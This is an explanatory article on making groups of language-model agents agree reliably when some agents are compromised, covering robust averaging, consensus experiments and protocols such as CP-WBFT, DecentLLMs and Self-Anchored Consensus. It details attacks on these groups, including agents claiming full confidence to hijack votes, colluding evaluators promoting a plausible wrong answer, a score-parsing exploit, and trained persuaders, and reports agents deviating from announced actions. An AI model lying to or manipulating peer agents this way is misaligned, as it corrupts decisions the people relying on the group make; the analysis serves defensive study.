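Seven agents with two traitors can therefore have the hull guarantee for at most two numbers. This limit matters for language models because programs often represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers (commonly 768) that encodes its meaning. Exact agreement on a list of that length with the hull guarantee requires (768 + 1) × 1 + 1 = 770 participants if there is one traitor, and 1,539 if there are two. A smaller group can still agree on an embedding, for instance by broadcasting every agent's embedding and applying a fixed rule, but it can't guarantee that the result is a weighted average of honest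 ones. Even 770 agents would gain little from that guarantee, because an average of several embeddings may not correspond to any sentence an honest agent would endorse.

Milentijević and Schmid avoid the dependence on dimension by relaxing the requirement on the result. They take the smallest ball that contains all the honest vectors and require the result to lie within a fixed multiple of its radius from its centre. When messages arrive on time, their method needs only n > 3f, and the multiple is √6 (about 2.45). The radius of the ball around the honest agents' current values shrinks by at least 13 percent per round, so reducing it to a hundredth may take up to 33 rounds. When delays are unpredictable, the method needs n > 4f and the multiple rises to about 6.3.

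Another substitute is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted vectors. Its breakdown point, the share of inputs an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far, is one half in any number of dimensions, whereas a single input can move an ordinary average that far.

To see why, imagine that each vector pulls on the result with the same force, however far away it is. The median is the point where these forces balance. At a point far from five honest vectors, their pulls would be in nearly the same direction and would outweigh those of two compromised agents, so the median can't be there. When f of n agents are compromised and the honest vectors fit in a ball of radius R, this argument puts the median within R/√(1 − (f/(n − f))²) of the ball's centre. For seven agents, that is 1.09R with two compromised and 1.51R with three.

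The agents still need to broadcast their vectors first, because different lists would give different medians. The geometric median also lacks the hull guarantee. In the traffic example, it is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which leaves a quarter of the traffic unassigned, compared with half when each number is trimmed separately.

### Smoothing out small disturbances

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing robustness of LLM-driven multi-agent systems through randomized smoothing*, use randomised smoothing, which runs a model many times on slightly altered copies of its input and combines the outputs. Small changes to the input then have little effect on the combined output, and the samples give a probabilistic guarantee for changes up to a certain size. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

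Hu and colleagues apply smoothing twice in each round. An agent first estimates each neighbour's position by querying it repeatedly. It then runs its own model repeatedly on slightly altered versions of all these positions and averages the results. In their simulations, aimed at uses such as aerospace, smoothing stopped attacks and hallucinated values from spreading while the agents still reached consensus.

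Trimming tolerates lies of any size from at most f agents, while smoothing tolerates only disturbances up to a certain size. Smoothing therefore suits honest agents whose answers vary at random, a problem that trimming does not address directly. It protects less against a determined liar, who can give the same false answer to every query, and a lie of 50 among values near 12 may well be larger than the guarantee covers. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, since with 100 samples at each step, an agent with six neighbours would trigger 700 model calls per round.

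## Whether language-model agents can follow a protocol

Every guarantee so far assumes that honest agents follow the protocol exactly. A company can describe the task in each agent's prompt and rely on the model to carry it out, or it can write the protocol as ordinary software that calls the model only to get an opinion. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this choice matters a great deal, even when no agent is compromised.

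### Asking agents to agree on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested prompted agents in a simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round it sends the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if the agents stop in time, the honest ones all hold the same number, and at least one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another.

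Groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents played 600 games in total with no compromised agents, and only 41.6 percent of the games succeeded. The agents used Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, small open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B against Qwen3-8B | 67.4% against 15.8% |
| Groups of 4 against groups of 16 | 46.6% against 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B told that all agents are honest, against told that some may be traitors | 75.4% against 59.1% |

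A conventional program would succeed every time in one round, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The prompt contained no such rule. Its instructions were to look at what most others were proposing and help reach consensus, but at the start there is usually no majority to follow.

Warning the agents about traitors lowered their success rate and roughly doubled the time they took to agree, although no traitors were present. Berdoz and colleagues describe the more successful prompt as leaving traitors out, but its text states that all agents are honest. The experiment therefore compares a warning with an assurance, and doesn't show how agents would perform if the prompt mentioned neither traitors nor honesty. The warning prompt was also inconsistent, because one line required all agents to propose the same number while another required this only of honest agents.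 An agent that took the first line literally might wait forever for a traitor to propose that number.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) found a similar sensitivity to wording in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*. In their game, four agents each earn the most if all of them cooperate, but an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing. When the prompt told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, the whole group cooperated in 5 percent of rounds. When the same restriction applied but the prompt didn't mention it, the whole group cooperated in every round. This second prompt also left out the number of players, and it raised cooperation from 70 to 100 percent even when agents could see every message. Awareness of the restriction therefore may not explain the whole difference.

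Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four compromised agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The attackers could propose any number and adapt to the discussion, but they had to send everyone the same message and could not forge or block messages. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely stopped on a bad result and mostly ran out of rounds, so liveness failed far more often than safety. The stopping rule made stalling easy because, if all four attackers in a group of twelve refused to vote to stop, all eight honest agents had to do so in the same round. A stall does less harm than releasing a back door, but it is enough to delay a security patch.

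### Trimming the numbers before the model reads them

In Anand and Pappas' version of the game, 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B often failed to agree even though less than a third of the group was compromised. Success required less than in Berdoz and colleagues' game, because any common number counted and the agents didn't have to vote to stop. However, each agent saw only the previous round's numbers, without justifications.

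Anand and Pappas repeated the experiment at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They also tested a trimming filter, in which code removes the f lowest and f highest numbers before passing the rest to the model. Each figure below comes from ten runs.

| Temperature | No filter: 0, 2 and 4 compromised | With filter: 2 and 4 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80%, 80%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
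| 0.5 | 70%, 10%, 30% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.7 | 90%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 90% |

Ten runs per setting are too few to estimate success rates precisely. At temperature 0.5 with two compromised agents and no filter, the success rate ranged from 10 to 70 percent across five sets of runs, which did not all have the same number of rounds. The results are clearer with six or nine compromised agents. Only one of 60 unfiltered runs succeeded under limits of 10, 20 or 30 rounds, so allowing more rounds did not help.

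The filter also worked when f was set too high. Anand and Pappas set f to 6 when 0, 2 or 4 agents were actually compromised, and all 30 runs succeeded. Without the filter, the success rates were 60, 30 and 20 percent, respectively. The improvement with no compromised agents shows that the filter does more than remove lies. With 15 agents and f = 6, it discards twelve numbers and leaves the model only two or three from the middle of the list, so the code largely determines the decision.

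The convergence proof for trimming requires a fixed averaging rule, but the model still chose the next number itself, so no theorem guarantees the near-perfect experimental results with the filter. The failures without the filter do not contradict the one-third theorem, because that theorem applies to agreement algorithms and a prompt to converge is not one.

The filter kept working beyond the one-third limit because the attackers were weak. They pushed towards the extremes that the filter removes, and their prompts did not mention the filter. They also sent the same number to everyone, whereas the proof of the limit needs a traitor that sends different messages to different agents. Without this equivocation, all honest agents in a fully connected group receive the same list, and a program that applies a fixed rule to the list gives them all the same answer. Trimming keeps that answer within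 the range of the honest agents' numbers as long as most agents are honest. Even with nine compromised agents out of 24, a conventional program would have succeeded against any attackers that could not equivocate.

### Do larger models agree more reliably?

Both experiments used models far weaker than the best available in 2026. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 uncompromised agents to agree on either 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours, which is easier than agreeing on one of 51 options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 69 and 67 percent of cases.

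*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied how group size affects agreement. Agents chose one at a time between two arbitrary options, after seeing everyone's current choice. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did so in none.

For most models, the chance that an agent picks option A closely followed the formula ½(1 + tanh(βm)), where m is A's lead as a share of the group and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 30 agents favour A and 20 favour B, m is 0.2, and the next agent picks A with probability 60 percent if β = 1 and 83 percent if β = 4. Even in a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore stays in agreement only if β is above roughly (ln N)/2, which is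 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, which makes agreement in larger groups harder still.

Newer models differ in whether they reach agreement. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) had six copies of a model discuss a question in free text and state their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 groups ended with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6, while the DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max groups stayed split, with spreads of 59 to 76. Testing the agents in pairs would have given the wrong prediction, because DeepSeek moved furthest towards a single neighbour's number and Claude moved least.

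Gao's second staffing task shows a similar divide. Six agents had to notice that two of their facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. When they could exchange explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups reached an accurate result with close agreement in all 40 runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol groups did so in only five. Gao set the agents to low reasoning effort and never asked them to agree, so they might do better under other conditions.

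Agents in a mixed group may also differ in influence. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) grouped 12 agents running a larger model with 12 running a smaller one from the same family, and gave each set its own meaningless label. The agents then repeated labels to one another in random pairs. In the four families tested, the larger model's label won 67 to 83 percent of the time. The bound f is a count of compromised agents, unweighted by influence, so a compromised agent with a stronger model than its peers might sway an open discussion by more than its one vote.

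These tasks all differ from Berdoz and colleagues' game, so they don't show how well a frontier model would play it. A frontier model would probably do much better than Qwen3-14B, but a high success rate is still weaker than a guarantee that covers every run and every attack.

### Agreeing without following the rules

A group can also agree in a way that breaks the protocol. Yang started groups of Qwen agents with low or high estimates of how much of the Earth's surface is water, such as 15 or 90 percent. Both kinds of group ended near 71 percent, which is correct but violates the rule that approximate agreement must stay within the range of the starting values. A model that overrides its assigned input when its own answer is correct may also do so when its answer is wrong. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) likewise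 found that agents usually converged, but on an opinion that depended more on the topic and the models' biases than on their starting opinions.

On questions with a right answer, agreeing too soon may be a bigger problem than stalling. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and reports premature consensus in 71 percent of failed debates, compared with 20 percent of successful ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that model groups given the starting beliefs of human groups reached full consensus more often than those human groups did, even after accounting for people who did not take part in the discussion.

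### Putting the rule in the prompt

Agents do better when the prompt states an exact rule. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs both neighbouring forks to eat. If every agent takes one fork and waits for the other, the group stalls and nobody eats. When all agents moved at once, groups stalled in 25 percent of runs with GPT-5.2, 55 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13 percent for agents that moved at random.

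Hasan and BusiReddyGari then added a paragraph to Gemini's prompt telling even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left. This makes some neighbours reach for the same fork, so one of them is left with none and the circle of waiting agents breaks. None of the next 20 runs stalled. Three rounds of discussion before each move also eliminated stalls, but one round made little difference.

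The models can evidently follow a short rule, although 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16 percent, and no one in this game tried to talk the agents out of the rule. In the runs with three rounds of discussion, agents took the action they had announced only 76 percent of the time. If a protocol required agents to do what they announced, those that didn't would count as Byzantine.

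Longer protocols also leave more room for error. The oral-messages vote among seven agents takes 1,092 messages. If models handled each message correctly 99.9 percent of the time and errors were independent, only about a third of votes would be free of errors. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents compute an answer from data divided among them. The best of three open models, DeepSeek V3.1, had an average success rate of 37 percent. It reached 62 percent on the simplest group of tasks, which included finding the value held by a majority, something ordinary code does easily. Agents often exchanged the data they needed but then failed to combine it correctly.

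### Letting code run the protocol

The safer design is to let code run the protocol and ask the model only for its judgement. In the software-release example, each of the seven models would be wrapped in a small program that shows it the changed code and the test results, asks for "approve" or "reject", and treats any other answer as a rejection. The program would then sign the vote, refuse to sign another for the same decision, and handle all the messages, counting and deadlines. The model would never read protocol messages, so agents 6 and 7 could not use them to persuade it.

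Companies can use published protocols for Byzantine-robust coordination. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models could produce a known agreement algorithm on request but often failed at first on a problem with no existing solution.

Each agent's vote must be final because the quorum argument assumes that an honest agent votes only once. If agents could change their votes, "approve" might collect five votes in one round and "reject" five in the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers to 64 of 100 exam questions after reading other agents' answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one.

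Ruan and colleagues' system, Aegean, lets models discuss a problem while software counts their answers. Once enough agents have settled on an answer, the software accepts it and cancels any unfinished work. This made Aegean 1.2 to 20 times faster on average than the alternatives they tested, with accuracy within 2.5 percent of theirs. However, the only failure Aegean tolerates is an agent that stops responding. It also assumes that a model shown several answers will produce one as good as the best of them, which may not hold if an attacker argues well for a bad answer.

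Banning discussion altogether could reduce accuracy, since Gao's agents needed one another's explanations to reach the right answers. The company could let the agents talk first and then have the code collect a single final vote from each. The protocol's guarantee would cover only the count, so a trained persuader could still change honest agents' votes during the discussion.

The code must also be correct. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a flaw in their own protocol for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose eight honest agents split five to three for "insufficient", and two compromised agents vote "support". The vote is then tied at five each, the published tie-break rule resolves it in favour of "support", and the protocol issues a valid certificate for that verdict. Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines of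 code that require the winner to have a lead. Bugs like this are easier to handle than a model's occasional lapses, because developers can reproduce them and fix them for good.

Even when the protocol's code is correct, the model still has to judge whether a proposal is safe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that an agreement protocol can correctly carry out a valid command that deletes the only usable backup.

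## Choosing among written answers when some agents lie

Software can't count or sort written answers the way it can votes or numbers. Suppose some users can't log in after the release, and the company asks its seven agents why. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 correctly blame an expired security certificate. Agent 4 is honest but wrongly blames an overloaded database. The compromised agents 6 and 7 blame the firewall and recommend switching it off. All seven texts are worded differently, so none has a majority, and a trimming filter can't discard the highest and lowest because texts have no numerical order.

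Discarding the texts that differ most from the others doesn't work well either. Xu and Ounis turned agents' explanations into embeddings and measured the angle between each one and the centre of the honest group. A tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away, while the typical attack, which kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning, was 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A filter strict enough to exclude the attacks would also exclude many honest texts. Requiring a tighter output format reduced the spread of honest explanations twentyfold and made the attacks stand out, but agents could then no longer answer in free text.

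However, an agent can check a diagnosis, for instance by looking up the certificate's expiry date. Reliable checking can withstand far more compromised agents than a vote can.

### When one right answer is enough

Suppose the task is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. Six of seven agents are compromised, but the honest one finds the factors and sends them to everyone. Anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the answer, and can reject the six lies in the same way. If there were more honest agents, they would all accept the same answer, because the number has only one pair of prime factors.

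This is consistent with the one-third limit. In the theorem, validity depends on the honest agents' starting inputs, and no agent can check whether another is lying about its input. Here the right answer depends only on the question, though at least one honest agent still has to find it. The argument also covers only questions with a single right answer. If two software patches would both fix the login problem, two honest agents might install different ones, so the group would still need an agreement protocol.

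Most written answers are harder to check than a multiplication. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automated verification, cites a test in which a language model judging answers to competition maths problems accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. At that rate, about two of six wrong answers would pass, and the reader would have to choose between them and the right one. An attacker can do better by tailoring answers to the judge. In another test, a single symbol or a generic opening phrase led Llama-3-70B to accept a non-answer 80.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 14.6 percent for GPT-4o.

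Newer models still make many mistakes when they write programs to check answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on this task, including GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. Such a checker rejects most lies but also many honest answers.

The three protocols below differ mainly in who judges an answer: the agent that wrote it, a separate panel, or each agent that receives it.

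### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a three-step method called confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT) in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*.

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence c between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour whose confidence is higher.
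3. The system groups the agents by answer. For each answer r, it computes the average confidence (1/|A_r|) Σ c_i over the set A_r of agents that support it, and picks the answer with the highest average.

In the stated version, the model is prompted to write its confidence as a number from 0.00 to 1.00 after its answer. The internal version reads the confidence from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it writes.

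In the Llama models tested, one layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The method averages these lists over the answer's tokens T, h = (1/|T|) Σ h_t, and compresses the average to 256 numbers, P(h). It then computes the confidence c = σ(w · P(h) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues fitted the weights w and b to questions with known answers, so that c estimates whether the answer is right. On new maths questions, this probe classified about 85 percent of answers correctly.

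The protocol ranks answers by confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so it is not really a weighted vote, despite its name. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six that agree on another answer with a confidence of 0.90. That lets a single good agent prevail over six bad ones, but the reverse could happen just as easily.

### The report of six bad agents in seven

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works even when six out of seven agents (85.7 percent) are Byzantine. They tested it on school maths problems and on safety questions, such as whether a model should explain how to kill someone in a video game. The table shows some of their results.

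| Task and network | Source of confidence | Agents with the right answer, before and after | System's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, all agents linked | Stated | 70.0%, 90.0% | 90% |
| Maths, all agents linked | Internal | 14.3%, 100% | 100% |
| Safety, all agents linked | Stated | 25.7%, 30.0% | 30% |
| Safety, all agents linked | Internal | 14.3%, 100% | 100% |
| Maths, all links through one bad agent | Internal | 14.3%, 28.6% | 100% |

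The "Byzantine" agents in these tests were weaker models that followed the protocol. When agents stated their confidence, the agent labeled honest ran GPT-4o-mini and the other six ran GPT-3.5-turbo. Those six tried to answer correctly, reported their confidence sincerely, and adopted better answers when they saw them. By this report's terminology, all seven agents were honest, though six were more likely to be wrong.

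The fault was mild, as the starting accuracy of 70 percent in the first row shows. Seven agents answering ten questions gave 70 answers, of which 49 were right. The GPT-4o-mini agent gave at most ten of these, so the six "Byzantine" agents gave at least 39 right answers out of 60.

In the test of the internal probe, the honest agent ran Llama 3.1 8B and the other six ran the older Llama 3 8B. The starting accuracy of exactly one in seven means the six older models were wrong on every question. Because the number of supporters only breaks ties, using six copies of the same model adds little difficulty. The test mostly measures whether the probe assigns higher confidence to the newer model's right answer than to the older model's wrong one.

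Each task used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. Even if the questions had been chosen at random, a method that gets a quarter of questions wrong would still answer all ten correctly about 6 percent of the time.

The last row of the table shows another limitation, which is that the protocol relies on an honest collector to compute the final answer. When every message had to pass through one bad agent, only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer, yet the system's final answer was right every time. The agents therefore did not agree among themselves, and the collector must see every agent's response and confidence.

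The internal probe also needs every agent's activations. A company that runs all seven models on its own machines can collect them, but one that rents models through a commercial interface usually can't. If an agent belongs to someone else, its owner could send invented activations. Even with full access, the probe might still miss lies, because Zheng and colleagues trained it to recognise honest mistakes, and a model instructed to lie may have different activations.

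### What happens when an agent overstates its confidence

An attacker can exploit stated confidence by always claiming 1.0. Every honest agent that hears this claim and is less confident in its own answer then adopts the attacker's answer. In a fully connected network, all honest agents hear the claim.

Lee and colleagues tested this attack with four agents running GPT-5, two running GPT-4o and one liar. On 30 commonsense questions in a fully connected network, average accuracy across all seven agents fell from 69.0 to 14.3 percent. After the exchange, the GPT-5 agents did no better than the GPT-4o agents, with both groups answering only about 13 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell less in networks with fewer links, where not every agent heard the liar directly.

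Stronger models did not solve the problem. In another test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol each solved every problem from a 2025 maths competition on their own. After exchanging answers with three liars under CP-WBFT, they were right on only 10 percent of the problems. The liars made up three of the seven agents, half the share that Zheng and colleagues reported CP-WBFT could tolerate.

### Scoring by a separate panel

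In DecentLLMs, Jo's leaderless system, worker agents write answers and a separate group of evaluator agents scores them. The system assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that agents sign their messages, and that each group has an honest majority.

1. The user sends the question to all workers. Each writes an answer without seeing the others' and sends it to the evaluators by reliable broadcast, so that a worker can't show different answers to different evaluators.
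2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. They cover contradictions of known facts, invented facts, failure to follow the question, inconsistency with its context, and faulty logic.
3. The evaluators broadcast their scores to one another in the same way. For each answer i, they compute the geometric median, the point z that minimises Σ ‖z − A_i^k‖, where A_i^k is the list of five scores from evaluator k. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

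Since the honest evaluators all hold the same scores and apply the same formula, they choose the same answer. Unlike CP-WBFT, the protocol therefore achieves agreement in the classical sense. It tolerates dishonesty in almost half the group, which is expected because an ordinary vote can do the same when messages are signed and arrive on time.

On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo compares this with 64 for a system that accepts a leader's answer with two thirds of the votes, and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. But Jo simulated these two systems by assuming that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass. Real leaders would sometimes propose better answers, so DecentLLMs' advantage is probably smaller.

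The harder question is how well the evaluators judge. Jo publishes the scores from one run with eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Worker 7's correct answer won, but worker 8's wrong answer came close, with two honest evaluators giving it 100 out of 100.

This allows an attack that Jo did not test. Jo's lying evaluators promoted an answer containing an advertisement, which honest evaluators scored very low. They could have promoted worker 8's plausible mistake instead. Suppose two liars join the eight honest evaluators and give worker 8's answer 100 and every other answer 0. The table uses the ordinary median of the total scores as an approximation, because Jo doesn't publish the five separate scores.

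| Answer | Totals from the eight honest evaluators | Median without liars | Median with two liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 7, right | 66, 82, 83, 84, 96, 99, 100, 100 | 90 | 83.5 |
| Worker 8, wrong | 49, 66, 66, 82, 85, 95, 100, 100 | 83.5 | 90 |

The two answers switch places in the ranking, and every other right answer also scores below 90. Two liars in ten are well within the limit, and the combined scores stay within the range of the honest ones. Staying within that range isn't enough to select the right answer when honest evaluators disagree this much.

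In Jo's own test, the promoted answer needed many more liars to win because it was so poor. The answer with the advertisement did not win until seven of the 15 evaluators lied. Jo's exact assumption allows at most six, but seven is still a minority, so an honest majority alone was not enough. Under the bound in the section on trimming, seven liars in 15 can move the geometric median outside the ball that contains the honest scores, to 2.07 times its radius from the centre. The ordinary median of the totals would have stayed within the honest range, and the best right answers would have beaten the advertisement by 66 to 39.

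*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) also uses the geometric median to combine judges' scores. It uses the median instead of trimming because the median doesn't require an estimate of how many judges are corrupt. With 30 percent corruption, a jury of three small models with a combined 38 billion parameters did better than the best single judge, which had 675 billion. The remaining error shrinks as the jury grows, but only to the extent that the honest judges don't make the same mistakes.

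### Whether DecentLLMs proves a gap in the theory

In the April 2026 survey of threats to AI agents, Chu writes that Jo and Park "formally characterize" a gap in classical Byzantine fault tolerance. According to Chu, they prove that agents with random outputs need ways of verifying answers that no classical protocol provides.

In the DecentLLMs paper, Jo describes a protocol, states its assumptions and reports experiments, but gives no theorem about random outputs. The protocol even relies on classical reliable broadcast to distribute both answers and scores. Jo mentions the difficulty of getting consistent outputs from language models only as a topic for future work on feeding AI answers into blockchains.

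The gap is real but narrower than Chu suggests. Classical protocols can handle random answers by recording each one before the agreement starts, as PBFT does with votes, but they don't provide a way to tell whether a recorded answer is right. DecentLLMs tries to do this with evaluators, so its guarantee depends on how accurate their scores are.

### Scoring by each receiver

Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) has no panel or leader, and each agent judges for itself what it hears. Lee and colleagues designed it for networks in which agents may hear from only some of the others. In every round, each agent i does the following.

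1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores every answer r_j it received, as well as its own. The score s_(i→j) = φ_i(x, r_j) is between 0 and 1, where x is the question and φ_i is agent i's own model, with instructions to solve the problem first and then estimate whether the answer is correct.
3. It drops the F neighbouring answers with the lowest scores, where F is the number of bad neighbours it is meant to withstand.
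4. It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores, along with its own answer, and asks for a revised answer. The prompt tells the model to prefer higher scores but to keep its current answer if it believes that answer is right.

Because the sender has no part in the scoring, claiming a confidence of 1.0 achieves nothing.

The table shows one round of the login example with F = 2 and invented scores. All seven agents are linked, and the two receivers shown are agent 1, which has the right diagnosis, and agent 4, which doesn't.

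| Author and diagnosis | Score from agent 1 | Score from agent 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: certificate | 0.80 (own answer) | 0.70 |
| Agent 2: certificate | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Agent 3: certificate | 0.70 | 0.50, dropped |
| Agent 4: database | 0.40 | 0.60 (own answer) |
| Agent 5: certificate | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Agent 6: firewall | 0.20, dropped | 0.30, dropped |
| Agent 7: firewall | 0.30, dropped | 0.55 |

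Agent 1 drops both lies and has no reason to change its answer. Agent 4 drops one lie and one correct answer, so agent 7's lie remains. But the three correct answers agent 4 keeps all score higher than its own, so it will probably switch to the certificate. If it does, all five honest agents will have the right diagnosis after one round.

The trimming filter for numbers discards the highest and lowest values, so an attacker gains little by submitting an extreme one. SAC discards only the lowest-scoring answers, because a high score is supposed to mean a good answer. If agent 7 writes a diagnosis that every honest agent scores at 0.95, the filter keeps it and the prompt lists it first.

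The scoring step also exposes the model to the attacker's text. If the model doesn't return a usable number, the software records 0.5, so an answer that confuses the scorer can outrank an honest one with a score of 0.4. The software also takes the first number in the reply and reduces anything above 1 to 1. If the model begins its reply with "Step 1" instead of outputting only a number as instructed, the answer gets a perfect score.

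### What the robustness results prove

Lee and colleagues' theory requires the network to be (F + 1)-robust, in the same sense as for trimming numbers. This means that at least one of any two non-overlapping groups has a member that still reads an answer from outside its group after dropping F answers. Filtering therefore can't split the network into two groups that both ignore everyone else, so information can keep spreading.

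If the filter makes agent 4 drop a good answer, every answer the agent keeps has at least as high a score. An agent with more than F neighbours always keeps at least one answer.

Neither property guarantees that the answer is right, because "comparable" refers to the receiver's own scores. Suppose agents 6 and 7 blame the database, as agent 4 does, and recommend deleting it. Agent 4 might score both answers at 0.9 and drop two correct ones. The theory's guarantee would hold, since everything agent 4 kept would score at least as high as what it dropped, but its best-rated answers would be the two lies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can reject correct answers and stay wrong.

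The surviving link may also lead to a compromised agent. If only one agent in a group has neighbours outside it, and that agent has F + 1 of them, up to F of those neighbours may be compromised. If the compromised neighbours score higher than the honest ones, the agent may drop every honest answer from outside and keep a lie. The network condition helps only to the extent that the scores separate good answers from bad.

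A fully connected group of seven is 4-robust, so the theory allows F = 3, one more than the classical limit of two. This doesn't contradict that limit, because SAC doesn't guarantee that the honest agents will finish with the same answer. As Xu and Ounis point out, it also produces no certified single outcome. If the company needs one diagnosis to act on, it must still take a final vote with an ordinary agreement protocol.

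### How well receiver scoring works

On the commonsense questions where CP-WBFT fell to 14.3 percent, Lee and colleagues found that average accuracy with SAC was 69.5 percent both before and after six rounds. The table gives their results for three maths tests, also in fully connected groups of seven. The figures are averages over all seven agents, including the liars.

| Test | Group | CP-WBFT, before and after | SAC, before and after |
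|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4 stronger, 2 weaker, 1 liar | 56.6%, 45.5% | 55.7%, 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 stronger, 2 weaker, 1 liar | 61.9%, 0.0% | 61.4%, 58.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 liars | 57.1%, 5.7% | 57.1%, 53.3% |

SAC resists this attack much better than CP-WBFT, but it improved on the agents' first answers only on MATH-500, where the honest agents ran small Qwen models. In the HMMT test, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents' accuracy fell from 100 percent on their first answers to 93 percent on their final ones.

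Results on the commonsense questions also varied widely between rounds, although the average was unchanged. The GPT-5 agents fell from 83.3 percent to 66.7 after one round, were at 70.0 after the fifth, and returned to 83.3 in the sixth. With only 30 questions, some of this variation is chance, but the result depends on when the exchange stops.

The protocol also requires many model calls. If all seven agents follow it, each scores seven answers and then writes a revision, which takes 56 calls per round and 336 over six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote.

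The comparison favours SAC because of how the lying agents behaved. They sent a weak model's answer to a different question and, under CP-WBFT, claimed full confidence in it. This exploits the weakness of CP-WBFT, while a receiver that reads the answer can easily see that it is unrelated to the question. The difference almost disappears against a model trained to persuade. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed one such model in a group of four, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from about 68 percent to 37 percent with SAC and 32 percent with CP-WBFT.

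## Persuasion and infection of honest agents

The trained persuader described above roughly halved the honest agents' accuracy without compromising any of them. This poses a difficulty for the theorems, which assume that at most f agents work for the attacker from the start of a decision to its end. That assumption is easier to defend for servers that vote in milliseconds than for language models that read one another's text for minutes or hours before deciding.

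### Attackers that choose or change their victims

A static attacker chooses its victims in advance, while an adaptive attacker can choose them later. This difference matters most when only part of a group speaks. Suppose a company has 100 agents and draws seven at random to judge each release. A static attacker that controls ten of the 100 will control three or more of the seven judges in only about 2 percent of draws. An adaptive attacker can wait for the draw and then compromise three of the judges.

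Dryja, Liu and Narula (2020), in *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries*, note that protocols that send fewer messages in this way need strong extra assumptions to withstand an adaptive attacker. One is that participants can erase memory. If an agent deletes its one-time signing key as soon as it has voted, an attacker who compromises it later can't make it sign a second vote.

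In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) described a mobile adversary that moves from one participant to another, modelled on a spreading computer virus. They allowed every machine to be infected at some point, as long as only a constant fraction were infected in any one round and detection kept pace with infection.

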